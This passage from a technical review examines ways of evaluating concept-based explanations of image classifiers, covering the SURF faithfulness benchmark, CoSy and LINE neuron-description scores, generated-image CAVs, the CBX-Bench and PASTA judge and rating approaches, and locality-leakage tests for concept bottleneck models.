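The check has some weaknesses. ConceptSHAP finds one set of concepts for all classes, but here its surrogate had to rebuild 2,048 activations from one number per class. The 9% on the perfect explanation probably reflects a failure of training, because a small network with suitable weights can reproduce all the class scores as long as the 100 weight vectors are independent.

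A larger problem is that the check uses only one concept per class. The importance then just scales the class score, and there is no second concept to swap it with. The check therefore does not cover the error in the twig example, although SURF's formula would detect it.

The random importances, which lie between 0 and 1, were also too small. The error for the true class suggests that they gave it roughly a sixth of its proper score. Scale therefore explains some of SURF's response, but not all of it, because the rank correlation between the surrogate's and the model's class scores fell from 1 to 0.13, and shrinking every score equally would hardly change the ranking.

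### The benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven discovery methods on the same ResNet-50, with five concepts per class. The last row of the table repeats the fully random explanation from the sanity check. That explanation had only one concept per class, so its scores are roughly comparable with the others.

| Method | How it finds concepts | MAE | EMD | Same top class | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
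| SAE | Sparse dictionary | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | Subspaces, from segmented images | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| MCD | Subspaces of several dimensions | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| ICE | Non-negative factorisation | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | Repeated non-negative factorisation | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | Directions that preserve accuracy | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
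| CDISCO | Singular value decomposition | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Random | Random directions | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% | 0.00 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the SAE puts about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes, and its ranking of the classes is only loosely related to the model's. The four lowest-ranked methods have no better MAE than random directions. Random directions probably produce scores so close to zero that all classes become almost equally likely, in which case an MAE of 3.17 is the error from predicting roughly zero for every class.

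But ICE and CRAFT clearly aren't random, since they agree with the model's top class on 98.9% and 90.6% of the images. Their errors are mostly in the other classes. Kumar and Ahuja say this is because most of the methods, including these two, find a class's concepts using only images of that class. The crow concepts come from pictures of crows, so nothing ensures that they give a sensible crow score to a picture of a goldfinch. MCD and HU-MCD have the same problem, but their concepts are subspaces of several dimensions, so the same number of concepts can capture more of the activations.

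An explanation that fails on SURF may still answer well the question of which features raise the goldfinch score, since that doesn't require an accurate crow score. The other classes' scores are needed to explain why the model preferred one class to another.

The ranking of the methods depends on the network and the task. On two other image classifiers, VGG11 and InceptionV3, the SAE again had the lowest MAE and EMD, but it matched the model's top class on only 62% and 72% of the images, against 83% and 89% for MCD. On a MobileNetV2 that predicts face attributes, MCD had a lower MAE than the SAE (2.83 against 3.16). On a vision transformer that estimates people's ages, the SAE's reconstruction differed from the model's estimate by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. The model's error in estimating the true age is about five years. All these networks were designed before 2025,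 and the ranking may not hold for newer ones.

### Wrong directions or wrong importances?

A bad SURF score can come from the directions or the importances, and SURF does not separate the two. It also treats every importance as a multiplier, though some methods' importances are not meant to be used that way. CRAFT, for example, uses Sobol sensitivity analysis to estimate the share of an output's variation that each concept accounts for. These shares, which lie between 0 and 1, can rank concepts correctly but still be wrong as multipliers.

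In experiments not included in the conference paper, Kumar and Ahuja kept each method's directions and fitted new importances that minimised the MAE. They used 49 concepts per class and a ResNet-50 that keeps separate activations for each of 49 image positions.

| Method | EMD, own importances | EMD, fitted importances | Same top class, own | Same top class, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 0.879 | 0.216 | 12% | 85% |
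| ICE | 0.977 | 0.308 | 2% | 80% |
| CRAFT | 0.799 | 0.420 | 21% | 74% |
| CDISCO | 0.985 | 0.968 | 1% | 1% |

Principal component analysis doesn't produce importances, so Kumar and Ahuja set them all to 1. They infer that the existing methods may find faithful directions but assign them inadequate importances. A user of ICE or CRAFT would therefore do better to recalculate the importances than to discard the concepts. For CDISCO, new importances hardly helped, so the problem seems to be its directions.

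If importances were fitted, random directions would score better as their number grew. SURF avoids this by fitting nothing, so extra random concepts only add noise to its total. Anyone who fits importances first should compare the result with that of an equal number of random directions fitted the same way.

### The number of concepts

More concepts should make an explanation more complete, but people can keep only a few items in mind at once. Discovery papers have usually picked a number, such as 10 for ICE and 25 for ACE and CRAFT, without much justification. Kumar and Ahuja suggest increasing the number until the SURF error stops falling.

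This worked only for MCD and HU-MCD, whose errors fell steadily and then levelled off. The SAE improved at first and then fluctuated. ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the two measures. One possible reason is double counting. If a method splits "yellow belly" into two nearly identical directions and gives each the full importance, a linear sum counts the concept twice.

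Rankings can also change with the number of concepts. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD with few concepts and less faithful with many, which complicates the HU-MCD paper's claim, based on a deletion test, that HU-MCD is more faithful. CRAFT is a more extreme case. With one concept per class, Kumar and Ahuja measured an EMD of 0.231 on a standard ResNet-50 trained on Caltech-101. With five concepts, the EMD in the benchmark is 0.878. The two networks were trained somewhat differently, so the number of concepts may not account for the whole difference, but a single SURF score for CRAFT means little unless that number is stated.

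### Linear sums and nonlinear computation

A linear surrogate does not disadvantage a last-layer explanation, because the computation it has to reproduce is also linear and a perfect score is possible. But it can penalise a correct explanation of an earlier layer. Suppose a unit in an earlier layer outputs 1 if the image shows both a yellow belly and a black crown, and 0 otherwise. "It needs both" is an accurate and easily understood explanation, but a linear surrogate would score it poorly because any weighted sum of the two concepts is wrong by at least 0.25 on average over the four possible combinations.

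Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that SURF doesn't apply to intermediate layers and leave an extension to future work. They still have good reason to want a simple surrogate, because an arbitrarily complex one can hide how hard the explanation is to understand. But a rule such as "both must be present" is simple without being linear, and an extension would have to allow for such rules.

The restriction to the last layer also means that SURF tests only whether an explanation describes how the head weighs the network's final features. It doesn't test whether the explanation describes how earlier layers computed those features, for example by combining edges into stripes and stripes into a striped belly.

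### What the completeness guarantees add

An explanation is complete if its concepts account for all of the model's output. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, separate several errors that the word can cover. An encoder turns activations into concept scores, and a decoder turns the scores back into activations. The reconstruction error is the typical distance between the original and the rebuilt activations. The fidelity error is the typical difference between the model's output and the output that its head computes from the rebuilt activations. The model completeness error is the smallest error that any head at all could achieve from the concept scores. They prove that

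$$\text{completeness error} \le \text{fidelity error} \le L \times \text{reconstruction error},$$

where $L$ is the most by which the head can magnify a difference between activations. If $L$ is 3 and the reconstruction error is 0.5, the class scores are off by at most 1.5.

SURF measures a kind of attribution error, which compares the model's output with the sum of the individual concepts' contributions. ICE's own surrogate measures fidelity. Kůr and colleagues show that the attribution and fidelity errors are equal if the decoder and head are both linear (apart from constants) and each concept's contribution is what the decoded head gives it. At the last layer, reducing a method with a linear decoder to a weighted sum therefore adds no error if the weights are right. Any additional error in SURF comes from the importances.

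The way ICE's importances were computed may explain part of its poor result. Kůr and colleagues describe ICE's weights as the ones that make the contributions add up to the reconstructed class score. Kumar and Ahuja say they computed the importances with TCAV. If they used TCAV scores, which are shares of images with a positive derivative, rather than the derivatives themselves, the importances were on the wrong scale to be summed.

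Kůr and colleagues tested their bounds on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using five kinds of encoder and decoder with 5, 25 or 50 concepts. The bounds always held but were often loose. At the last layer, the fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound computed from the reconstruction error, because most of the reconstruction error was in directions that the head is not very sensitive to. A small reconstruction error, which SAE training aims for, therefore guarantees a small output error, but the output error can still be small when the reconstruction error is large.

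They also trained more flexible heads on the concept scores, which reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9%. Flexible surrogates therefore do not always inflate faithfulness much. In this experiment, most of the error came from information that the concept scores had lost. This result does not affect Kumar and Ahuja's other complaint, that the earlier surrogates ignore the importances.

### Does the model use the concepts?

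Explanations that use different concepts can both get a perfect SURF score. Suppose the goldfinch score is $a_1 + a_2$ and a photograph has the activations $(2, 1)$, so it scores 3. One explanation uses the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which contribute 2 and 1. Another uses $(2, -1)$ and $(-1, 2)$, which contribute 3 and 0, so it credits the whole score to one concept. Both explanations get a perfect SURF score because their contributions sum to $a_1 + a_2$ for every possible image.

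An imperfect surrogate may agree with the model on familiar images only because its concepts usually occur together with whatever the head responds to. If the head applied the listed weights to the listed concepts, the agreement would hold for any image. Kumar and Ahuja tested this with the 49-concept explanations, after fitting both the importances and the effect of each concept's position. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the EMD for non-negative matrix factorisation rose from 0.097 to 0.254, and agreement on the top class fell from 97% to 71%. Small changes to the images, designed to make the surrogate and the model disagree, raised CRAFT's EMD from 0.135 to 0.679. They raised the EMD for directions that Kumar and Ahuja had optimised for faithfulness from 0.009 to 0.388. The published benchmark uses only ordinary test photographs, so a low error on it is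 weaker evidence of faithfulness than it appears.

SURF also does not measure whether a concept means what its name suggests, because the names do not enter the formula. Kůr and colleagues say that the meaning of concepts needs a separate evaluation, and Kumar and Ahuja recommend reporting SURF together with an analysis of interpretability. Their own optimised explanation of a vision transformer shows why this is needed. With one direction per class, it reproduced the model's outputs with no measurable error by recovering the head's weight vectors. Each of these directions can only be accurately named after its class, so the explanation amounts to saying that an image is classified as a goldfinch because it looks like one.

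## Generated images and model judges in place of concept labels: CoSy and CBX-Bench

SURF does not test whether a concept's name is right, and tests that do usually need human concept labels. Instead of these labels, CoSy uses generated images to measure how a network responds to a named concept, and CBX-Bench uses models that process both images and text to grade how good an explanation looks.

### Testing a neuron's description with generated images

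*CoSy* (short for "Concept Synthesis"; Kopf, Bommer et al., 2024) scores written descriptions of individual neurons. A neuron is one unit of a layer, and in convolutional layers CoSy averages its activations over all image positions. Several methods produce such descriptions automatically. CLIP-Dissect picks the word whose CLIP scores across many images best match the neuron's activations. INVERT picks the dataset label whose images the neuron best separates from the rest, and MILAN uses a captioning model to write a free-form description.

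Suppose one of these methods describes a neuron as "yellow feathers". CoSy tests the description in three steps:

1. Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image generator, produces a set of images from a prompt that contains the description.
2. The network processes these images and a set of control images, and CoSy records the neuron's activation on each. The control images are ordinary photographs of the kind the network learned from.
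3. CoSy compares the two sets of activations.

Let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be the activations on the control images and $b_1, \dots, b_m$ those on the generated images. The two scores are

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[a_i < b_j], \qquad \text{MAD} = \frac{\bar{b} - \bar{a}}{s_a}.$$

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the share of pairs in which the generated image activates the neuron more than the control image does. The mean activation difference (MAD) is the gap between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation $s_a$ of the control activations. For example, if the control activations are 1, 2 and 3, their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1. Four descriptions might then score as follows:

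| Activations on two generated images | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 2.5 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2.5 and 5 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 1.75 |
| 2.5 and 10 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 4.25 |
| 4 and 6 | 6/6 = 1.00 | 3.00 |

The first description is no better than a random one. The AUC depends only on which activation is higher, so raising an activation from 5 to 10 more than doubles the MAD but doesn't change the AUC. Once every generated image has a higher activation than every control image, the AUC cannot rise further.

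Kopf and colleagues checked the scores on output neurons, whose correct names are known because each neuron stands for an ImageNet class. In four networks, the correct names had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, while randomly chosen names had 0.44 to 0.49. The neurons also responded about as strongly to generated images as to photographs of the same class. But these classes are mostly objects, which are easier to generate than abstract patterns.

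A high score also doesn't show that the neuron responds only to the described concept. If a neuron responds to anything yellow and its description is "goldfinch", the generated goldfinches will activate it more than nearly all the control images, so the AUC will be close to 1 even if bananas and taxis activate the neuron just as much. The generated images also differ from the controls in background and style, a problem that synCUB's edited pairs largely avoid.

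### Results from 2024 and 2026

In the original comparison, Kopf and colleagues sampled 50 neurons from a late layer of each network. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) later ran CoSy on 100 neurons per network to test a new method. The table gives average AUCs for the four networks that appear in both papers. Places365 is a collection of scene photographs.

| Network and training images | MILAN, 2024 | CLIP-Dissect, 2024 | INVERT, 2024 | CLIP-Dissect, 2026 | INVERT, 2026 | LINE, 2026 |
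|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

MILAN did little better than chance on CoSy in 2024. Kopf and colleagues attribute much of this to descriptions such as "white areas", "nothing" and "similar patterns", which are hard for an image generator to draw. They argue that a good explanation should be easy to understand anyway. This is a fair criticism of "nothing", but "white areas" is clear to a person and may be correct. CoSy may therefore underrate correct descriptions of colours and simple patterns. This may also partly explain why all the methods scored worse on earlier layers, where neurons tend to respond to such features.

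LINE searches for a description of a neuron by trial and error. A language model proposes a concept, Stable Diffusion XL generates five images of it, and LINE records the neuron's average activation on them as the concept's score. The language model then receives the scores so far and proposes another concept. After ten rounds, it also proposes a more general concept based on the best three, and LINE keeps whichever concept scored highest. In one case, the search moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting", which activated the neuron more.

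LINE had the highest AUC and MAD on all six networks that Zaigrajew and colleagues tested. But LINE's search maximises the response to generated images, which is nearly what CoSy measures, and it uses the same image generator as CoSy's default. INVERT had a similar advantage in 2024 because it chooses labels by their AUC, although it computes that AUC on photographs.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also report a measure that LINE does not optimise, the correlation between a neuron's activations across images and how well each image fits the description according to the VLM SigLIP. LINE scored highest on four of the six networks, but a method called Describe-and-Dissect did better on both networks trained on Places365. All the average correlations were below 0.1, so even the best descriptions explained very little of the variation in activations between images.

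The size of LINE's lead is also uncertain. On the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, INVERT scored 0.96 in 2024 and 0.88 in 2026, while LINE scored 0.97. The drop in INVERT's score is probably too large to come from sampling different neurons, given how much scores vary between them, so something else in the set-up must matter. CoSy scores are therefore safest to compare within a single paper.

### Can generated images stand for a concept?

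CoSy assumes that generated pictures of yellow feathers affect a network the same way photographs do. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (May 2026) tested the closely related assumption that generated pictures can replace photographs as the examples for a CAV.

Astolfi and colleagues used 41 concepts, including textures such as "striped", materials such as leather and objects such as a steeple. Three generators each produced 200 pictures per concept from fixed prompts. The team then fitted CAVs from these pictures in four networks trained on ImageNet and compared them with CAVs from photographs. They measured importance with Visual-TCAV, a version of TCAV that estimates how much a concept contributes to a class score, not just the direction of its influence.

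| Average over all concepts | Photographs | Flux 1.1 | GPT-Image-1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the CAV from photographs | – | 0.541 | 0.539 | 0.588 |
| Similarity among one concept's pictures, by CLIP | 0.743 | 0.858 | 0.911 | 0.876 |
| Difference in importance from the photographs' score | – | 0.039 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Fall in importance after removing the concept | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.016 |

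The CAVs from generated pictures only partly matched those from photographs. The match was good for "honeycombed" (0.71 to 0.87, depending on the generator) and poor for "cast iron" (0.16 to 0.31). On average, the match was no closer than Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found for CAVs fitted to photographs without the concept, though they used a different fitting method.

The generated pictures also varied too little. Astolfi and colleagues repeatedly drew two separate samples of a concept's pictures and fitted a CAV to each. At every sample size, the two CAVs were more alike for generated pictures than for photographs. An analyst who treated a stable CAV as a sign of quality would therefore prefer the generated pictures for the wrong reason.

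The differences in importance are large compared with the effects being measured. Swapping photographs for generated pictures changed a concept's importance by about 0.04, while removing the concept from the class images lowered it by 0.031 on average. The comparison is rough because the 0.04 was calculated without regard to the direction of the change, while the 0.031 takes direction into account.

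For the removal test, GPT-Image-1 removed each concept from photographs of the concept's class, for example grass from pictures of golf balls. If a CAV represents grass, its importance for "golf ball" should then fall. It fell about half as much with CAVs from generated pictures as with CAVs from photographs.

Most of the changes were close to zero, probably in part because some concepts rarely appear in their assigned class. Asparagus, for instance, was paired with "stone wall" and rodents with "leopard". To check the edits, Astolfi and colleagues compared the fall in importance with the fall in the network's class probability and found a rank correlation of 0.656. This suggests the edits removed something relevant, but an edit that damaged the golf ball along with the grass would also lower both importance and class probability.

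The study uses photographs as the standard, although CAVs from photographs also pick up whatever tends to appear with the concept. A mismatch therefore shows that the two CAVs are not interchangeable, but not which one is wrong.

CoSy requires less of its generated images, which only have to activate a neuron that responds to the concept. Their lack of variety could still inflate a neuron's score. If the generator produces only bright male goldfinches, a neuron that doesn't respond to the duller females can get a perfect score for the description "goldfinch".

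### CBX-Bench: five models grade an explanation

Descriptions of neurons are only part of an explanation, which must also identify the concepts that mattered for a particular image. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, August 2026) grades whole explanations from CBMs. It works for CBMs with different concept lists and needs no concept labels.

The judges are five multimodal models, which take an image and text as input: InternVL3.5-8B, two sizes of Qwen3.5 and two of Gemma 4. Each receives the image, its true class, the class that the CBM predicted, and up to five concepts with their weights. A concept's weight is its score multiplied by the classifier's weight for the predicted class, rescaled so that the weights shown add up to 1.

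Each judge grades the explanation with a whole number from 1 (extremely poor) to 9 (excellent). The prompt lists four criteria: whether the concepts are relevant to the class, whether their weights are sensible, whether they cover different aspects of the image, and whether they support the prediction, even if it is wrong. The benchmark adds up the five grades, subtracts 5 and divides by 40, which gives a score between 0 and 1. For example, grades of 7, 6, 8, 5 and 6 add up to 32, so the score is (32 − 5)/40 = 0.675.

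To validate this council of judges, Karadag and colleagues asked people, mainly students, to compare explanations from three CBMs on 300 images. Three people judged each of the 900 pairs, choosing the more useful explanation or calling the two equally good or equally bad. All three agreed on only 31% of the pairs, so the task is hard for people too.

| Human judgements used for comparison | Agreement with the council | Expected by chance |
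|---|---|---|
| Majority preferred one explanation | 70.7% | 50.0% |
| Majority preferred one or called it a tie | 56.9% | 34.9% |
| All three preferred the same explanation | 83.3% | 50.0% |

The council is clearly better than chance, but 70.7% is probably a little optimistic, because Karadag and colleagues tried three grading scales and two ways of combining the judges, then kept the pairing that agreed best with these same human judgements. The benefit of having five judges is also uncertain. The best single judge, the larger Qwen model, agreed with fewer of the clear preferences (63.3%) but did slightly better than the council when ties counted (57.5% against 56.9%). The sum of five grades is rarely tied, which helps only when people have a clear preference.

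Karadag and colleagues had good reason to grade each explanation separately. When they instead asked a judge to choose the better of two explanations, swapping their order changed the answer in 17% to 33% of cases, depending on the judge.

They then ranked five CBMs on 100 images from each dataset. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Model | CUB, score | CUB, class accuracy | ImageNet-100, score | ImageNet-100, class accuracy |
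|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaBM | 0.71 | 76.9% | 0.74 | 75.1% |
| VLG-CBM | 0.59 | 75.8% | 0.55 | 73.2% |
| CBM-Suite | 0.49 | 86.7% | 0.55 | 81.6% |
| Label-free CBM | 0.49 | 74.3% | 0.50 | 72.0% |
| V2C-CBM | 0.31 | 83.0% | 0.37 | 84.1% |

The council's scores do not simply track accuracy, since V2C-CBM is the most accurate model on ImageNet-100 but has the lowest score. On Places365, the three models with available results score within 0.03 of each other, and differences that small may not mean much with only 100 images.

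CaBM, which classifies an image from a written caption, ranked first, but this result needs independent confirmation. CaBM was not in the human study, so nobody has checked whether people share the council's preference for it. Judges trained on images and text may favour concepts taken from a caption. Three of the five people who built CBX-Bench also developed CaBM.

### PASTA: learning to predict human ratings

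CBX-Bench uses human judgements only to choose and check its model judges. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model on human ratings. Their framework, PASTA, covers 14 heatmap methods and six concept-based ones.

Twenty-four people, all based in India, gave 633,000 ratings on a five-point scale. Four questions asked whether an explanation matched the rater's own reasoning, could be trusted, was easy to understand and would be clear to people from different backgrounds. Two more asked how much the explanation changed when the image was altered. On all but the last question, people rated heatmaps better than concept-based explanations.

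PASTA predicts these ratings by feeding the explanation to a VLM such as CLIP and training a small network on the output. It overlays a heatmap on the image, but it enters a list of concepts as a sentence. In its standard form, the predictor therefore does not receive the image that a concept list describes, so unlike the CBX-Bench judges, it cannot detect that a listed concept is missing from the image.

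Kazmierczak and colleagues tested the predictor on new images and new explanation methods. On the question about the rater's own reasoning, the best version had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the most common human rating. An individual rater reached 0.84, though that rater's own vote counted toward the most common rating. For ratings of ease of understanding, the predictor's correlation was only 0.25. The predictor captures general preferences but is a weak substitute for asking people.

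### A convincing list can describe a model that ignores it

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) reports the objection that human evaluations cover only plausibility. The same objection applies to models used in place of human raters.

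In CBX-Bench, a judge's grade depends on the image $x$, the true class $y$, the predicted class $\hat{y}$ and the displayed explanation $e$, so we can write it as $J(x, y, \hat{y}, e)$. The network is not an input. Because each judge always gives the same answer to the same input, two networks that produce the same prediction and the same explanation for an image must get the same grade, however differently they work inside.

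For example, suppose three CBMs classify the same goldfinch correctly and all display "yellow belly 0.6, black crown 0.4":

- The first responds to the belly and the crown, and these two concepts supply all 10 points of its goldfinch score.
- The second recognises the species by its beak and fills in the usual attributes of a goldfinch.
- The third has a side path from the activations to the class, which supplies 9.9 of the 10 points. The belly adds 0.06 and the crown 0.04, but rescaling turns these into 0.6 and 0.4.

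The council would give all three the same grade. Hiding the belly would reveal the flaw in the second model, and a surrogate error such as SURF's would reveal the flaw in the third if it were calculated with the original contributions.

The wording of the CBX-Bench prompt obscures this limit. One criterion is called "Concept Faithfulness", but its question for the judge is "Do weights reflect plausible discriminative importance?", which the judge can answer from general knowledge about goldfinches. Karadag and colleagues caution that a high rank does not prove an explanation is fully faithful.

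A faithful explanation can also score poorly. If a network identifies goldfinches by a twig, an explanation that reveals this will rank below one that conceals it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a court judge who relies on a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in this setting, because the judge believes it.

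PASTA provides some evidence that explanations people rate highly are not necessarily faithful to the model. Kazmierczak and colleagues compared human ratings with four versions of a faithfulness measure, and every correlation was between −0.07 and 0.11. The comparison covers only methods that mark image regions, because the measure alters pixels and does not apply to concept lists. The measure is also noisy, since the results of such tests depend on what replaces the pixels. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same difficulty for language models, where conclusions about faithfulness can vary with the task and the model.

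Kazmierczak and colleagues also showed that raising an explanation's rating can make it less faithful. They modified RISE, which builds a heatmap from randomly masked copies of the image, so that it could favour masks with a high predicted rating. In one example, relying entirely on the rating raised it from 4.13 to 4.32 but lowered the faithfulness measure from 0.098 to 0.033, and the heatmap began to highlight some irrelevant regions and omit relevant ones. In a second example, the rating rose from 2.82 to 3.15 and faithfulness hardly changed. Two examples are too few to show how common the problem is.

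### The case for ratings

Ratings still matter because faithfulness alone does not make an explanation useful. A person would rightly give a poor rating to Kumar and Ahuja's optimised explanation, which had no measurable error but only restated the class. Kazmierczak and colleagues argue more generally that people cannot act on an explanation they do not understand, however faithful it is.

Ratings also reveal faults that a surrogate error does not, such as five concepts that all mean "yellow", or a concept that is clearly not in the picture. A low rating is informative even when the explanation is faithful, because it may indicate a problem with the model.

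But a rating only measures whether people accept an explanation, and they can accept one without understanding the model. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that what matters is how well the user understands the model's reasoning, and that pursuing plausibility for its own sake is an ethical problem. Skirzyński and colleagues' robot benchmark comes closer to measuring usefulness, because it checks whether correcting a model's concepts leads to better decisions.

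It is safer to use ratings to choose among explanations that have already passed a faithfulness test. PASTA offers limited support for this. When Kazmierczak and colleagues picked the heatmap with the highest predicted rating for each image, average faithfulness was 0.063, compared with 0.058 across all methods. Selecting by rating did not lower average faithfulness, but both figures are low and neither involves a concept-based explanation.

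## Locality tests: whether a concept score depends on the right object

Locality tests alter one part of an image and record which concept scores change. This can show whether a "yellow belly" score came from the belly or from the bird's head, which ratings can't show.

Suppose an image shows a triangle on the left and another on the right, and a concept bottleneck model (CBM) gives the concept "triangle on the left" a score of 0.95. If we replace the right-hand triangle with a square, the score should stay the same, because nothing on the left has changed. If it drops to 0.60, it depends partly on the wrong object. An accuracy test would miss this, because 0.60 still rounds to 1, the correct label.

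### Scenes with independent shapes

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built a set of such scenes for *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*. Each scene has $k/2$ locations, each holding either a triangle or a square. "Is a triangle" and "is a square" are separate concepts at each location, so a scene has $k$ concepts in all, and a two-object scene has four. The dataset has versions with one, two, four and eight objects.

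The shapes are independent, so the shape on the right gives no information about the shape on the left. Using the wrong object therefore does not help a network and is not a sensible inference.

Let $g(x)_j$ be the score for concept $j$ in image $x$. The concept's local region, $L_j(x)$, is the smallest set of pixels that determines whether the concept is present. Raman and colleagues define three measures.

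Locality leakage is the largest change in the score that any alteration outside the local region can produce:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\max_{x' = x \text{ on } L_j(x)} |g(x')_j - g(x)_j|.$$

One locality test repeatedly adjusts the pixels outside the relevant region in whatever direction changes the concept score most. The resulting image may not resemble any training image.

Locality intervention uses only real images from the dataset. The formula is the same, except that $x'$ is the image that has the same true value for concept $j$ but the most different score for it. This holds the concept's label fixed, but not the pixels in its region. Two yellow bellies can differ in lighting or angle, so on photographs some of the score difference may come from the belly itself.

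Locality masking covers a region with a plain colour. Relevant masking is the average change in a concept's score when the mask covers its own region, and irrelevant masking is the average change when the mask covers the region of a different concept. For "triangle on the left", an imaginary model might give these results:

| Change to the scene | Score before | Score after | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
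| Most damaging pattern on the right | 0.95 | 0.15 | Leakage: 0.80 |
| Another scene with a triangle on the left | 0.95 | 0.90 | Intervention: 0.05 |
| Mask over the left object | 0.95 | 0.45 | Relevant masking: 0.50 |
| Mask over the right object | 0.95 | 0.93 | Irrelevant masking: 0.02 |

### Perfect accuracy, high leakage

Raman and colleagues trained convolutional networks with three to seven layers. All of them learned to identify every shape correctly, but leakage was at least 0.4 in every version of the dataset and above 0.9 for the seven-layer networks. Deeper networks leaked more even when the number of parameters, or the area of the image that each unit received input from, stayed the same. This pattern did not hold for small networks without convolutions, where leakage with 15 units per layer was 0.97 for one layer and 0.74 for three. The paper's advice to prefer smaller models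 therefore needs some caution.

Changes to the training did not eliminate leakage. Networks trained for at least 30 passes through the data had perfect accuracy and leakage of at least 0.9. A strong penalty on large weights reduced leakage to 0.5 but also reduced accuracy. Training on deliberately disturbed images left leakage between 0.6 and 0.9.

Two newer designs, the concept embedding model and ProbCBM, leaked less.

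| Model, synthetic scenes | Leakage | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM, seven layers | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| ProbCBM | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

Raman and colleagues recommend the newer designs, but the masking results favor the standard CBM. If a model uses only the correct object, it must give the same score, $s$, once that object is masked, whether the shape was a triangle or a square. The score changes by $1-s$ if the concept was present and by $s$ if it was absent, which averages 0.5 when both are equally common. Masking any other object should not change the score. The standard CBM's changes of 0.50 for the correct object and 0.05 for the wrong one are close to this ideal. In the newer models, masking the wrong object changed the score almost as much as masking the correct one.

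A leakage of 1.00 shows that some engineered pattern on the right can completely reverse the score for the left, but it does not show that an ordinary square there would do the same. Image networks are generally vulnerable to such patterns, and even fairly small changes were enough in some of these scenes. The intervention measure comes closer to testing the effect of an ordinary square, and it was only 0.06 in the eight-object scenes when the training images covered half of the possible shape combinations.

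Training on more combinations lowered the intervention measure on both the synthetic scenes and photographs. Raman and colleagues conclude that diverse training data helps concept predictors distinguish concepts. However, they reduced diversity by removing images, so the networks trained on fewer combinations also had less data.

### Birds and everyday scenes

For photographs, Raman and colleagues used CUB and ten kinds of object from COCO. In COCO, the mask covers an object's bounding box. In CUB, it covers the pixels near the centre of a body part, except those closer to another part.

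| Model | CUB, own part masked | CUB, other part masked | COCO, own object masked | COCO, other object masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 | – | – |
| Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

Small changes are to be expected on CUB, because most of the 112 attributes are absent from any one bird, and covering the belly can barely change a "blue belly" score that is already close to zero. The problem is that the two CUB columns are nearly equal, so masking the wrong part changes a concept's score about as much as masking the right one. The same happened when the mask was an average colour instead of black.

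The standard CBM separates the two cases better on COCO. ProbCBM has a higher ratio there, three to one, but both of its numbers are tiny. A model can have a high ratio even if its scores barely respond to anything and give a user little information about the object in the picture.

### Is it wrong to use context?

In photographs, one part of a bird is often good evidence about another. Raman and colleagues prove that a model can exploit this to predict a concept without looking at it. Suppose it already knows some other concepts perfectly, and $s$ of them provide clues. Each clue occurs in at least a share $\beta$ of images, and when it occurs, it gives the right answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The error can then be as low as

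$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

If five clues each occur in half of the images and are right 95% of the time, the error is at most $0.05 + 0.5^5$, or about 8%. The second term is the chance that no clue occurs, assuming the clues occur independently. Bird attributes often occur together, so the real error could be higher.

Raman and colleagues nevertheless treat reliance on context as a fault. Someone who reads "white tail" in an explanation takes it as evidence. If the model inferred the tail from the head, the reader is mistaking a guess for an observation, and the guess will be wrong for any bird with an unusual combination of features. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, make a similar point about a picture of a cow. A model can predict hooves from the features that usually accompany them, but telling a user that hooves were decisive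 doesn't help if none are visible.

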